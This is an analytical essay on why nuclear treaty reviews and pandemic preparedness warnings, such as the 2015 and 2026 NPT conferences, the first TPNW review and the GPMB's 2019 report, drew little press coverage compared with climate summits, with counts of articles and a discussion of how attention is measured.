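# Why nuclear and pandemic review meetings draw little public attention, and what that suggests for AI governance meetings

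## The meetings, their purpose and how public attention is measured

Several of the treaties and institutions that deal with catastrophic risks hold meetings on a regular schedule. Members of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the main agreement against the spread of nuclear arms, meet about every five years to review how they are carrying it out. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) meet every May at the World Health Assembly. Governments also hold a UN climate summit every year, usually in November. All these meetings concern dangers that could kill very large numbers of people, and journalists know the dates long in advance. But climate summits reliably raise coverage of climate change, while most nuclear reviews and health assemblies get little coverage outside the specialist press.

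Two nuclear review meetings took place in New York in 2026. NPT members met from 27 April to 22 May, two months after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran, and failed to agree on a final text. The parties to a newer treaty, which bans nuclear weapons outright, finished their first review on 4 December. *Will the NPT Review End Successfully?*, an article on PassBlue, a news site that covers the UN, quotes Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese diplomat who presided over the NPT meeting. He offered a possible explanation for the lack of attention at the start, saying that diplomacy "rarely produces the dramatic breakthroughs that capture headlines". He is probably right, but climate summits rarely produce such breakthroughs either, and they still draw attention.

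### The NPT and its veto

The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It had 91 parties at its first review in 1975, according to *History of the NPT 1975-1995* by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the meetings. It now has 191. The treaty is a bargain in three parts, which diplomats call pillars. Under non-proliferation, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspection. Under disarmament, the five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) promise to negotiate in good faith towards giving up their weapons. Under peaceful use, every member may develop nuclear energy and share in the technology. Many non-nuclear states have complained since 1975 that the treaty's members press them on their duties and neglect those of the nuclear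 powers, so a good deal of each review consists of one side examining the other's obligations.

The conference tries to produce a consensus outcome document, a final text that it adopts only if no member state objects. The document records political commitments, while the legal duties lie in the treaty, so PassBlue's description of such a document as "binding" is too strong. After the 2026 conference ended without one, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, reminded reporters that the treaty's obligations remained in force, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

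A review conference reaches consensus when no government formally objects to the text, even if some dislike parts of it. Ebo and Prizeman (2026) distinguish this from unanimity in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*. Any of the 191 members can therefore block the text, but this veto is a custom rather than a rule. The conference's rules allow the president to call a vote once all efforts at consensus have failed and a further 48 hours have passed. Adopting the text would then require two thirds of the states present and voting, including a majority of the states taking part in the conference. Ebo and Prizeman, both UN disarmament officials, point out that no review conference has ever adopted a decision this way. Most governments think a disarmament text would be politically weak if the nuclear powers had voted against it, and it is hard to see who would carry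 it out.

At the 1985 conference, for example, the non-aligned states had drafted two resolutions, one for a moratorium on nuclear tests and one for a freeze on nuclear arms, and could have forced a vote on both. Everyone understood that voting would end any chance of an agreed declaration. The sponsors therefore settled for having the drafts printed in the Final Document, and the conference adopted the declaration.

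Review conferences often end without an agreed final declaration. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) lists declarations from four of the eleven conferences, in 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010. Those in 1980, 1990, 1995, 2005, 2015, 2022 and 2026 ended without one. Reaching Critical Will also counts 1995 as a success because the parties extended the treaty indefinitely that year, but they did not agree on a review of it, so UNODA's count seems better. In 2022 Russia objected on the last day to language about Ukraine. In 2026 the obstacle was a paragraph on Iran's breaches of its obligations, which included a line that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Do produced four versions of his draft but did not put the last one forward for adoption. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that Russia, China and Iran then blocked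 even a fallback, a procedural decision on how to run future reviews.

### The ban treaty

Impatience with that veto helped produce the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW). Its supporters chose to negotiate under UN rules that allowed voting, and adopted it in 2017 by 122 votes to 1, with the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining. The treaty, in force since 2021, bans developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. By the opening of the 2026 review it had 75 parties and another 26 signatories, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). No nuclear-armed state has joined.

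Under Article 8 of the treaty, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the UN Secretary-General convenes a meeting of the parties every two years, a review conference after the first five years, and further reviews every six years. When consensus fails, the parties may decide by a two-thirds vote without the waiting period the NPT requires, though they have not yet needed to. The first review ended with a political declaration and nine decisions, all adopted by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). The parties agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off the trust fund that might pay for it. They also rejected the idea of nuclear deterrence, as the news agency Jiji Press reported in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). These outcomes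 commit, at most, states that had already renounced nuclear weapons.

### Health and climate

The World Health Assembly is the yearly meeting in Geneva of WHO's member states, which include nearly every country. It sets WHO's policy and budget. Most of its resolutions are only recommendations, but on paper it has more legal power than either nuclear review. It can adopt regulations on certain subjects, including the international spread of disease, and these bind every member that does not opt out in time. It can also adopt treaties by a two-thirds vote, which bind the states that ratify them. In May 2025 it adopted one, the Pandemic Agreement, on preventing and responding to pandemics. Governments cannot sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing dangerous pathogens and the benefits of studying them, such as vaccines.

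Alongside the Assembly, an expert panel called the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board (GPMB) reports on how ready the world is for health emergencies. WHO and the World Bank convened it in May 2018. It built on the work of a task force and a panel that the UN Secretary-General had created after the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016. Its members work independently of both conveners, but they can only urge action. *A World at Risk* (2019), the GPMB's first annual report, urged political action to prepare for emergencies.

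Climate policy also pairs a meeting of governments with an expert body. A Conference of the Parties (COP) is the yearly summit of the members of the 1992 UN climate convention. The parties never agreed on a voting rule, so they too work by consensus, although in Cancún in 2010 the chair declared consensus over Bolivia's objection. Few COP decisions are legally binding, but the parties have adopted two major treaties at COPs, the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015, which bind the countries that ratified them. The expert body is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies set up in 1988. Its scientists assess published research in cycles of roughly five to seven years, and government delegates approve each summary line by line.

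| Body | Who convenes it | How often | What it produces | Whom it can bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT Review Conference | Member states, with UNODA as organiser | About every five years; next in 2031 | An outcome document, if no member objects | Nobody beyond the treaty's existing duties |
| TPNW review | UN Secretary-General | After five years, then every six | A declaration and decisions | Its own parties at most |
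| World Health Assembly | WHO | Every year | Resolutions, regulations, occasional treaties | Members, through regulations and treaties |
| GPMB | WHO and the World Bank | About one report a year | Expert warnings and advice | Nobody |
| COP | Parties to the UN climate convention | Every year | Decisions, occasional treaties | States that ratify its treaties |
| IPCC | Member governments, under two UN agencies | Full assessment every five to seven years | Scientific assessments | Nobody |

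### Why a calendar might help

The standard account of how public attention rises and falls is the five-stage "issue-attention cycle" that the American economist Anthony Downs described in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). At first, experts worry about a problem but the public does not. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who are also confident that the problem can be fixed. In the third stage, people gradually learn what a solution would cost and who profits from the existing situation. They then become discouraged, threatened or bored, and another issue takes over. Finally, the problem enters a long period of low attention with occasional revivals. Downs expected this cycle mainly for problems that hurt a minority, arose from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful few, and had no lasting power to excite. He was writing about American domestic politics and relied on his own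 impressions rather than counts.

He noticed that the agencies and programmes governments create at the peak of concern usually survive after the public has moved on, which is especially relevant to review meetings. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested this by coding 2,071 creations, replacements and closures of US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. In five policy areas, including defence and welfare, such activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it.

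A review conference is an institution of this kind, and there is a decent argument that it should not only survive but also make Downs's occasional revivals of public interest happen on schedule. Journalists need a news peg, a dated event that gives them a reason to run a story now, and a standing danger seldom supplies one. More than 12,000 nuclear warheads exist, but about as many existed last week, so the number isn't news. A fixed date gives governments an occasion to state their positions, campaigners a deadline for their material and editors time to plan. However, Peters and Hogwood counted what governments did, and an institution can stay active for decades with little public attention. A fixed date also helps editors only if something newsworthy happens on it.

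### Four measures of attention

Nobody can observe public attention directly, so researchers use substitutes. The simplest is to count articles that contain certain words. The count depends heavily on which outlets are in the database, and it will rise for almost any topic if the database adds newspapers over the years. Searches also return irrelevant articles, such as stories about police officers in a search for "COP". A short news agency item counts as much as a front-page investigation. Republication also inflates the total. For example, the allAfrica report on the opening of the TPNW review is a story by UN News, the news service of the UN, which hosted the event. A database that includes both sites would count that story twice.

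Coverage share, the percentage of all articles in a set of outlets that deal with a subject, corrects for the size of the database, but it also changes with the amount of other news. If outlets publish 40 articles on a subject out of 20,000 in one month, and 40 out of 25,000 the next, during an election, the share falls from 0.2 to 0.16 percent even though the number of articles on the subject hasn't changed. Researchers also have to decide whether an article that mentions the subject once in its last paragraph "deals with" it, and that choice can change the share a great deal.

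Broadcast minutes are a tougher test of public attention. An American network's half-hour evening bulletin has a little over twenty minutes for news, so an editor who gives a minute to one subject has to take it from another. But the figures usually cover a handful of programmes in one country, with an ageing audience, and they leave out most of what people now watch online. For small events the figures are mostly zeros, and a meeting that nearly made the programme gets the same zero as one that no editor considered.

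Search interest reflects what the public does more closely than news coverage does. Google publishes it as an index on which 100 marks the busiest moment in the chosen place and period. Because the index is relative, a review conference charted alongside a war scare may round to zero even if thousands of people looked it up. The index also favours new topics, since people search for what they do not yet know and may not search for something that worries them steadily.

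### Attention to the danger and attention to the meeting

All four measures can also go wrong by counting issue attention as meeting attention. Issue attention is coverage of a danger in general, while meeting attention is coverage of a particular meeting about it. For example, a newspaper might publish 100 articles on nuclear weapons in May 2026, of which four report on the NPT Review Conference and 96 deal with Iran's uranium without mentioning the conference. Issue attention would then be 100 articles and meeting attention would be four. Somebody who searched the archive for "nuclear weapons" would correctly find that the conference coincided with intense coverage, but might wrongly conclude that the conference caused it.

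A search for a meeting's name can also miss coverage that the meeting prompted. An editor who knows that a climate summit is coming, for example, may commission a long feature on coral reefs that never mentions the summit. To learn how a meeting affects coverage of its issue, a researcher therefore has to compare coverage of the issue during the meeting with what it would have been otherwise, usually estimated from the weeks on either side. The researcher also has to count coverage of the meeting itself separately. For the 2026 NPT meeting, even a comparison with the surrounding weeks would be unreliable, because Iran was in the news before and after the meeting.

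## How much coverage nuclear review conferences received

*The 2015 NPT Review Conference Failure* (Meier 2015) assesses how much damage the failed conference did, and names a lack of public and political attention among the worrying signs. To support this point, Oliver Meier, a researcher at Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik, a foreign policy institute in Berlin, counted the articles that six newspapers had published on each NPT review conference since the end of the Cold War. The papers were the Guardian, the New York Times, the Washington Post, Le Monde, the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung and the Jerusalem Post. For each conference he searched about six weeks, from one week before the opening to one week after the close.

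| Conference | Main business | Result | Articles in the six papers | Average per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Whether to extend the treaty | Indefinite extension | 87 | 14.5 |
| 2000 | Next steps on disarmament | Agreed document | 22 | 3.7 |
| 2005 | North Korea, Iran, earlier disarmament pledges | No agreement | 34 | 5.7 |
| 2010 | Disarmament, a weapons-free zone in the Middle East | Agreed document | 68 | 11.3 |
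| 2015 | The same zone, the pace of disarmament | No agreement | 13 | 2.2 |

The 2015 conference got the least coverage of the five, with thirteen articles across six newspapers. That is about two per paper, so a paper that reported the opening and the collapse would have had nothing in between. The highest total was almost seven times as large. The average paper ran more than two articles a week on the 1995 conference and almost two a week on the 2010 one, which is respectable for a month of negotiations over drafts. The common complaint that the press ignores these conferences fits 2000 and 2015 well, but 1995 and 2010 poorly.

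Meier's count takes up one chart and one footnote of a working paper. He gives neither his search terms nor the figures for each newspaper, and he leaves out television and radio. He also reports raw numbers rather than shares of total coverage. Still, the two most obvious distortions probably didn't produce the pattern. Newspapers were losing staff and pages over these twenty years, but that would have caused a steady decline, whereas coverage tripled between 2000 and 2010. The Jerusalem Post had a special reason to follow the 1995 and 2010 conferences, since both dealt with Israel's undeclared nuclear weapons. But the 2015 conference broke down over the same subject, and Israel attended it as an observer for the first time since 1995. If the Jerusalem Post's interest explained the totals, coverage should have been high in 2015 too.

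The small numbers are more of a worry, because a single correspondent who filed ten stories would account for almost half of the total for 2000. I therefore trust the difference between 13 and 68, but not the one between 22 and 34.

### Four conferences before 2015

The 1995 conference gave journalists something no later one did, a decision with a deadline and legal effect that no single country could veto. The treaty's drafters had given it a trial period of 25 years, after which the parties had to decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for a further fixed period. In openDemocracy's *The NPT review conference* (2005), the disarmament specialist Patricia Lewis recalled that, alongside the extension, the parties strengthened the review process, agreed on principles and objectives, and passed a resolution calling for a zone in the Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.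 According to Lewis, most delegates believed that a world without nuclear weapons was within reach.

The six newspapers published only 22 articles on the 2000 conference, which suggests that the substance of an agreement does not by itself attract coverage. The conference agreed on an unequivocal commitment to nuclear disarmament and thirteen steps towards it, even though India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and the US Senate had rejected the treaty banning nuclear tests in 1999. Diplomats took the steps seriously. Johnson (2005), in *Politics and Protection*, found that two thirds of the opening speeches at the next conference stressed the need for more progress on them.

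They published 34 on the 2005 conference, which agreed on nothing of substance. Only 153 of the 188 parties attended, and Egypt blocked the draft agenda because it did not refer to the results of 2000. According to Lewis, the United States wanted no reference to the 1995 or 2000 agreements. The argument took up most of the first two weeks, leaving the committees about half of the conference for their work. Johnson wrote that by the last day the delegates could save only a document listing the participants, officials and papers.

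A procedural fight like this is hard to explain to a general reader, but the dangers behind it were easier to write about. North Korea had announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had been running a black market in nuclear technology. Iran meant to enrich uranium, and in his speech in New York its foreign minister insisted on its right to do so. A reporter could quote him and file a story about Iran without mentioning the agenda. That may be why a failed conference got no less press coverage than a successful one, although Meier's figures don't show what the 34 articles were about.

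In 2010 the conference reached agreement again, and several large American publications reported it. *Treaty Conference Close Sees NY Times, Washington Post Quoting CNS Experts*, a press notice from the Monterey Institute, a research institute in California, lists four of their stories. The New York Times ran "189 Nations Reaffirm Goal of Ban on Nuclear Weapons", and TIME emphasised the "surprising consensus". The Washington Post played down American expectations, and the Washington Times reported Israel's objections to the final text. The institute was advertising its own experts, so it listed only stories that quoted them, and there were certainly others. Even this partial list refutes the strongest version of the complaint, that the mainstream press never covers these meetings.

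The agreement was not obviously more important than the one in 2000. The parties adopted a 64-point action plan and called for a conference by 2012 on the Middle Eastern zone. Meier thought the plan's commitments were modest and the meeting did little more than confirm the nuclear status quo. But Barack Obama had promised in Prague the year before to seek a world without nuclear weapons, and had signed an arms reduction treaty with Russia a few weeks before the conference opened. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, also came to New York to speak. Editors were already following Obama's nuclear policy and could cover the conference as part of that story.

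I don't think the table shows that success attracts coverage, although the three conferences that reached their main goal averaged 59 articles and the two failures about 24. The 2000 conference doesn't fit that pattern, and five cases are very few. Review conferences also usually succeed or fail on or near their last day, when five of the six weeks in Meier's window have passed. The outcome can therefore explain how much newspapers wrote in the final week, but not in the weeks before, unless editors predicted it.

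### What people said about 2015

The 2015 conference dealt with important issues. In 2010 the parties had asked for a Middle East conference by 2012, but it had never taken place. Egypt now proposed that the UN Secretary-General take over from the three governments in charge (the United States, Russia and the United Kingdom) and call a conference within 180 days, without needing the agreement of every state in the region. The president of the review conference proposed a compromise that set a deadline of 1 March 2016 and kept a consensus requirement. On the last day the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada rejected it. That month 107 states backed the Humanitarian Pledge, an Austrian initiative to "fill the legal gap" on prohibiting nuclear weapons, which helped lead to the ban treaty two years later.

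The specialist press reported the failure. Kimball and Reif (2015) covered it in *NPT Conference Fails to Reach Consensus* for Arms Control Today, the magazine of an American arms control group. Physics Today covered it in *Nonproliferation treaty talks end in acrimony* (2015), published on 1 July, more than five weeks after the conference ended. Readers of both magazines already followed the subject. The evidence on general press coverage consists of Meier's count and what people said about the coverage at the time.

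David Lowry, a British campaigner and former director of the European Proliferation Information Centre, complained in the conference's last week that it had received "minimal media coverage". His article, *Pressing ahead with Trident, only the UK hasn't noticed*, includes a claim that could be checked. As the conference opened, the US government disclosed that it had 4,717 warheads in its stockpile as of September 2014, with about 2,500 more retired and waiting to be dismantled. It also promised to speed up dismantlement by 20 percent. According to Lowry, British newspapers, television and radio reported none of this. He doesn't say how he searched, and the claim is probably a little too strong. A shorter version, *Nuclear powers sanctioned*, appeared in the Morning Star, a left-wing daily, but it isn't independent evidence.

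Lowry put much of the blame on the British general election, which filled the news with what he considered trivia. The Guardian's Richard Norton-Taylor also lamented that the NPT was missing from the campaign. Elections do crowd out other news, but this one can't explain why the 2015 conference got so much less coverage than earlier ones. Only one of Meier's six newspapers is British, and Britain also voted during the first week of the 2005 and 2010 conferences, on 5 May 2005 and 6 May 2010. The 2010 conference still had the second-highest total in Meier's series.

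Two Americans made similar complaints. Jennifer Hahn, a documentary filmmaker, attended all four weeks to film a Hiroshima survivor who had come to address the delegates. In *When discussing nuclear disarmament, progress remains elusive at UN*, a report for the technology site Ars Technica, Hahn (2015) wrote that the conference "went virtually unnoticed in the press". In *No Progress on Nuclear Weapons Control*, William Boardman (2015), a writer for the site Reader Supported News, found little coverage and thought most of it unenlightening. But he also quoted a Washington Post report that called the conference a failure and blamed the dispute over the Middle East, so at least one major newspaper covered it. I would not put much weight on Boardman's judgement, because he opened the article by speculating that an Israeli aircraft may have dropped a neutron bomb on Yemen.

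All these people cared about disarmament, and three of them were campaigning, filming or arguing for more attention to it. People who spend a month at a conference usually think it deserved more coverage than it got, so these people might have written much the same in 2010, when the six newspapers published five times as many articles. Their accounts agree with Meier's count and suggest that the low figure did not result from his choice of newspapers. Without the count, though, they would not establish that 2015 was unusual.

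Lowry acknowledged that the British media discussed Trident, the country's nuclear-armed submarines, during the review conference. They did so because the Scottish National Party wanted to scrap the submarines and might have helped Labour into government. After the election they also reported claims by William McNeilly, a submariner, that security around the missiles was dreadful. British nuclear weapons were therefore in the news throughout the conference, but the conference itself received little coverage. Iran's nuclear programme was in the news too. Its government had accepted the outline of a nuclear deal in Lausanne on 2 April and completed the deal on 14 July, so the year's main nuclear negotiation was going on before and after the review conference, in other cities and among far fewer countries.

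### The danger without the meeting

In *Comparing Nuclear Threat Perceptions Among Policy Shapers and Opinion Makers* (2015), Kristine Bergstrom, an editor at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examined writing on nuclear weapons from September 2001 to September 2013. She used editorials from four American newspapers (the Wall Street Journal, the Los Angeles Times, the Washington Post and the New York Times) to represent elite opinion, and articles from five policy journals and magazines (Foreign Affairs, Foreign Policy, the Washington Quarterly, the National Interest and Survival) to represent expert opinion. She sorted the pieces by topic, excluding nuclear safety, and compared each topic's share of the total.

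Bergstrom found 861 editorials and 292 articles, which she considered relatively small numbers. The editorials come to only about 18 a year for each newspaper. The same newspapers published more than twice as much on climate change. Part of the gap between nuclear and climate coverage therefore exists before any meeting opens, so a comparison of meetings has to allow for it.

Iran's nuclear programme was the subject of more than a third of the newspaper editorials and more than a third of the journal articles. North Korea took up twice as large a share of the editorials as of the journal articles. In the year after its nuclear test of February 2013, the four newspapers ran thirteen editorials on the country's programme, while the journals ran five articles. The experts focused more on America's own arsenal, which was the subject of 21 percent of their articles but 8 percent of the editorials.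 They also devoted 14 percent of their articles to proliferation as a general phenomenon, which none of the 861 editorials took as their subject.

This is a problem for the NPT, because much of a review conference is about proliferation in general, including inspection standards, the rules for leaving the treaty and the balance of duties between nuclear and non-nuclear states. Editorial writers evidently preferred to write about a particular country's alarming actions, and they could write about Iran at any time without waiting for a conference. Important dangers with no current culprit also received little attention. Both groups gave less than 10 percent of their output to nuclear terrorism, although Obama had called a summit on it in 2010, and very little to a possible war between India and Pakistan, which many experts considered the most likely nuclear war.

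However, Bergstrom sorted the editorials by danger, not by meeting. Her twelve years include the 2005 and 2010 conferences, and an editorial on either one that dwelt on Iran could have been counted under Iran. Her count of zero for general proliferation therefore does not mean that no newspaper published an editorial on a review conference. Editorials also reflect what opinion writers chose to argue about, which can differ from what reporters covered. The survey does establish that American newspapers kept up a steady interest in nuclear weapons for twelve years but showed almost none in the general problem that the treaty exists to manage.

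A 2022 count compares coverage of a danger more directly with coverage of the diplomacy about it. Karl Grossman, writing for Fairness and Accuracy in Reporting (FAIR), an American group that criticises the press from the left, took up a complaint by a coalition of peace groups that journalists behaved as if the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) did not exist. His article, *Why Is There More Media Talk About Using Nuclear Weapons* (Grossman, 2022), which Common Dreams also published as *Why Isn't the Media Talking About Banning Nuclear Weapons?*, reports a search of Nexis, a large newspaper database. US newspapers mentioned "nuclear weapons" 5,243 times between 24 February 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine and Vladimir Putin began to hint at using them, and 4 August. Only 43 of those mentions, fewer than one in a hundred, came with a mention of the treaty, and most of the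 43 were in letters to the editor or opinion columns.

One of the peace groups also checked individual outlets. It reported that the New York Times had last mentioned the treaty in October 2020, when Honduras became the fiftieth country to ratify it and so triggered its entry into force. National Public Radio had last mentioned it in January 2021, when the treaty took effect, although the network had broadcast four substantial reports on nuclear weapons in the three months before the group checked. The group found a single mention on CNN's website, in an opinion piece by the co-president of a doctors' organisation that campaigns against nuclear weapons. The dates suggest that news outlets covered the treaty when it reached a milestone and then stopped.

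FAIR wanted more coverage of the treaty, and its comparison makes that case look stronger than it is. Most of the 5,243 mentions presumably came in stories about the war, and a reporter explaining a Russian threat has no particular reason to mention a treaty that neither Russia nor the United States has joined. A fairer test would have counted how often the same stories mentioned the NPT, to which both countries belong. Republished agency stories may also have inflated the total.

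The count can also be used to estimate coverage of meetings, though Grossman did not do this. The parties to the TPNW first met in Vienna in June 2022, in the middle of the period he covered. Almost any report of that meeting would have mentioned the treaty and contained the words "nuclear weapons", which are part of its name. The 43 mentions are therefore roughly the maximum number of reports in the database, and since most of them were letters and opinion pieces, the number of news reports must have been much lower. American newspapers hardly mentioned the meeting, even though it adopted a declaration and an action plan, the UN Secretary-General warned of annihilation, and public concern about nuclear war was higher than it had been for decades.

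### The ban treaty's first review

The first TPNW Review Conference took place in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, with Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa as president. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, sent a video message. allAfrica's report of the opening quotes Setsuko Thurlow, who was 13 when the United States bombed Hiroshima. She described how her sister and her sister's four-year-old child begged for water until they died. Journalists could also point to the expiry in February of the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, and to the failure that spring of the third NPT conference in a row.

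The parties named their declaration after the rising nuclear risks they saw. According to *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ* ("From banning nuclear weapons to abolishing them"), from the newsletter of Japanese disarmament campaigner Akira Kawasaki (2026), the declaration condemns both talk that makes the spread of nuclear weapons seem normal and moves to deploy new types. It also calls on every remaining country to join the treaty, as Jiji Press reported in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*.

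Much of the reporting came from Japan. On the second day, Jiji ran *Hibakusha Calls for Continued Efforts for N-Arms Abolition* (2026), about an appeal by a survivor of the atomic bombings. The New York correspondent for Akahata, the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, stressed in *核兵器は人類の脅威 なくす決意新たに* (2026) ("Nuclear weapons are a threat to humanity") that the vote for the declaration was unanimous. The news agency Inter Press Service carried Asagiri's opinion piece, *Japan to Skip Nuclear Ban Treaty Review* (2026).

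Japan is the only country to have suffered a nuclear attack, but it relies on American nuclear weapons for its defence and has not joined the treaty. By late 2026 its politicians were debating whether to loosen its three principles of not possessing nuclear weapons, making them or allowing them into the country. Kawasaki connected that debate to a new American nuclear cruise missile that might one day be stationed in East Asia. A Japanese editor could therefore treat the conference as a domestic story about elderly survivors at odds with their government.

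Outside Japan, the outlets that reported the meeting mostly already had an interest in the subject or the region. UN News, the news service of the organisation hosting the meeting, covered the opening. Arete News, a site devoted to international organisations, followed the meeting from beginning to end and published *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026). Islands Business, a magazine for the Pacific islands, published *Nuclear ban treaty review opens amid rising global threats* (2026). The United States, Britain and France tested nuclear weapons in the Pacific islands, and help for the victims is a local concern.

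This list may be incomplete, so we can't infer from it that all other outlets ignored the conference. Jiji, for instance, is a news agency, so its stories may have run in dozens of newspapers or in very few. A count like Meier's could settle the question, but he includes coverage up to a week after a meeting closes, so nobody can repeat his count for this conference before 12 December.

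## Pandemic warnings and health assemblies before COVID-19

On 18 September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board (GPMB) published its first annual report, *A World at Risk*, which warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. Fifteen weeks later, health officials in Wuhan reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases. The press covered the report at once, but most governments neglected it, and people now often cite it as a warning that everyone ignored.

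The Board had 15 members, including politicians, heads of agencies and experts. Its chairs were Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway and former head of WHO, and Elhadj As Sy, who headed the international Red Cross federation. Its staff, led by Alex Ross, wrote the report using seven review papers that the Board had commissioned.

The Board based its estimate of deaths on the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed as many as 50 million people, or 2.8 percent of the world's population. It noted that the population had since grown to four times that size and that travellers could reach any part of the world in under 36 hours. At the 1918 death rate, more than 200 million people would die today, so the Board's range must assume a milder disease or better medical care. For the economic loss, it relied on World Bank estimates that a pandemic as severe as 1918's would cost up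 to 4.8 percent of world output and a moderate one 2.2 percent.

GPMB asked for seven actions and set targets for each, to be met by September 2020:

1. Heads of government should pay for preparedness out of their regular budgets.
2. The G7, the G20 and similar groups should check whether their members had kept earlier promises.
3. Every country should appoint a senior coordinator and rehearse its response to an outbreak.
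4. Governments and donors should prepare for a lethal respiratory pathogen by investing in vaccines and antiviral drugs and agreeing to share genome sequences immediately.
5. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank should include pandemics in the economic risks they assess.
6. Donors should give poor countries more money for preparedness.
7. The UN should settle in advance who leads in an emergency, and run at least two exercises, one of them on the deliberate release of such a pathogen.

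### How far the warning spread

Two news digests by KFF, an American health policy organisation, list stories on the report by Reuters and Fast Company on 17 September; by CNN, the international development site Devex, the Guardian, Fortune and The Week on the 18th; and by Vox and Insider on the 19th. The Independent covered it in *World facing 'acute risk of devastating disease pandemics' which would kill millions* (Cockburn, 2019), and the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle in *World unprepared for pandemic, panel warns* (Camino Gonzalez, 2019). The specialist weekly digest *Vaccines and Global Health* (Center for Vaccine Ethics & Policy, 2019) led with the report.

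Other newspapers ran the Reuters story, including the Irish Times, as *World faces increasing risk of pandemics that could kill millions, panel says* (2019), the Saudi Gazette, as *World at risk of pandemics that could kill millions, panel warns* (2019), and the Japan Times (2019). The New York Daily News misreported the travel time. In *World unprepared for global pandemic that could wipe out 80 million people*, which the Jordan Times reprinted on 21 September, Vavra (2019) wrote that the pandemic could kill 80 million people in less than 36 hours.

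Together with a report by CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, these make thirteen stories, excluding reprints and digests. Meier also found thirteen articles on the 2015 NPT conference, but he searched six newspapers over six weeks. Only one of his six, the Guardian, is among the outlets here, and the other five may also have covered the Board's report. Nobody seems to have published a full count. Even so, the report came from a new and little-known panel and reached a general audience in several countries within two days, a wider reach than most days of a review conference get.

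The coverage was also brief. All thirteen stories had appeared by 21 September, and the Board held its official launch in New York on the 22nd, according to globalhealth.no's *World at Risk from Deadly Pandemics*. Reporters had therefore written about the report when it was published, and the launch added no more stories. The day after the launch, the UN held a climate summit in the same city, where Greta Thunberg gave the speech that most people remember from that week.

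Most of the headlines gave the possible death toll or said the world was unprepared. The Reuters story, as the Irish Times printed it, doesn't mention the seven actions or their deadline. A reader would have learned that a pandemic might come, but not what any particular government had failed to do about it. In CIDRAP's *Experts detail global pandemic readiness gaps, offer steps*, Ali Khan, a public health dean in Nebraska, objected that the main message wasn't new and that the Board hadn't proposed a new preparedness fund. Michael Osterholm, who directs CIDRAP, praised the report but wanted more specific targets. He worried that a pandemic would interrupt the manufacture of 151 lifesaving drugs and said "China is ground zero for preparedness", which would have made a more surprising story than another warning that the world was unprepared.

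### What governments neglected

Governments had neglected a good deal of advice before the Board reported. The International Health Regulations, a binding agreement that WHO's members revised in 2005, require every country to be able to detect, report and respond to outbreaks, but in 2018 only a third of countries had the required capacities. The G7 had promised at four meetings to help 76 countries build them, but its members never monitored whether they did so. *Preventing the next pandemic*, an opinion article in the Philippine newspaper the Inquirer, says that no government had fully funded or implemented the regulations. Ravelo's *New report warns of the consequences of inaction on preparedness* (Devex, 2019) reports that 59 countries had drawn up national plans for health emergencies, but none of the plans was fully funded.

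*World Leaders Failed to Heed Warnings and Prepare for Pandemic* (Kelland, 2020), a Reuters article, reported that the Board found little progress on its requests a year later. This is much weaker evidence of neglect than the failures the Board had documented in 2019, which governments had had years to correct. No government could have raised a budget, built laboratories and trained staff in the fifteen weeks between the requests and the first reports from Wuhan.

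Global Citizen, a campaign group, argued during the pandemic that governments had carried out some of the Board's recommendations, but its examples don't show that they acted on the Board's advice. The response to Zika in 2016 and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, a vaccine fund that dates from 2017, both preceded the Board's report. The third example, an $8 billion pledge by governments, was a response to COVID-19 itself.

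The warning returned to the news after it came true. The Weekend Leader's *Global pandemic warning was given last year* (29 March 2020) reported Brundtland's concern that the world had remained unprepared despite the warning. More press coverage in September 2019 might not have improved that preparation.

### Two more warnings that autumn

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which had helped prepare the Board's background papers, issued two more warnings in October 2019. On the 18th it ran an exercise called Event 201 with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation. Fifteen people from business, government and public health spent a morning in a New York hotel responding to a fictional coronavirus. In the scenario, the virus spread from pigs to people in Brazil and killed 65 million in eighteen months. On the 24th, with the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Economist Intelligence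 Unit, the centre published the first Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent and handle outbreaks.

The Index was easier to report because it gave editors in every country a ranking for their own country. The Washington Post covered it on the day it came out and stressed that no country was fully prepared. The United States ranked first, so the ranking itself was not alarming news for Americans. Two years later, Patel and Sridhar (2021), in *Toward Better Pandemic Preparedness*, cited that ranking as an example of a measure that the pandemic had upended.

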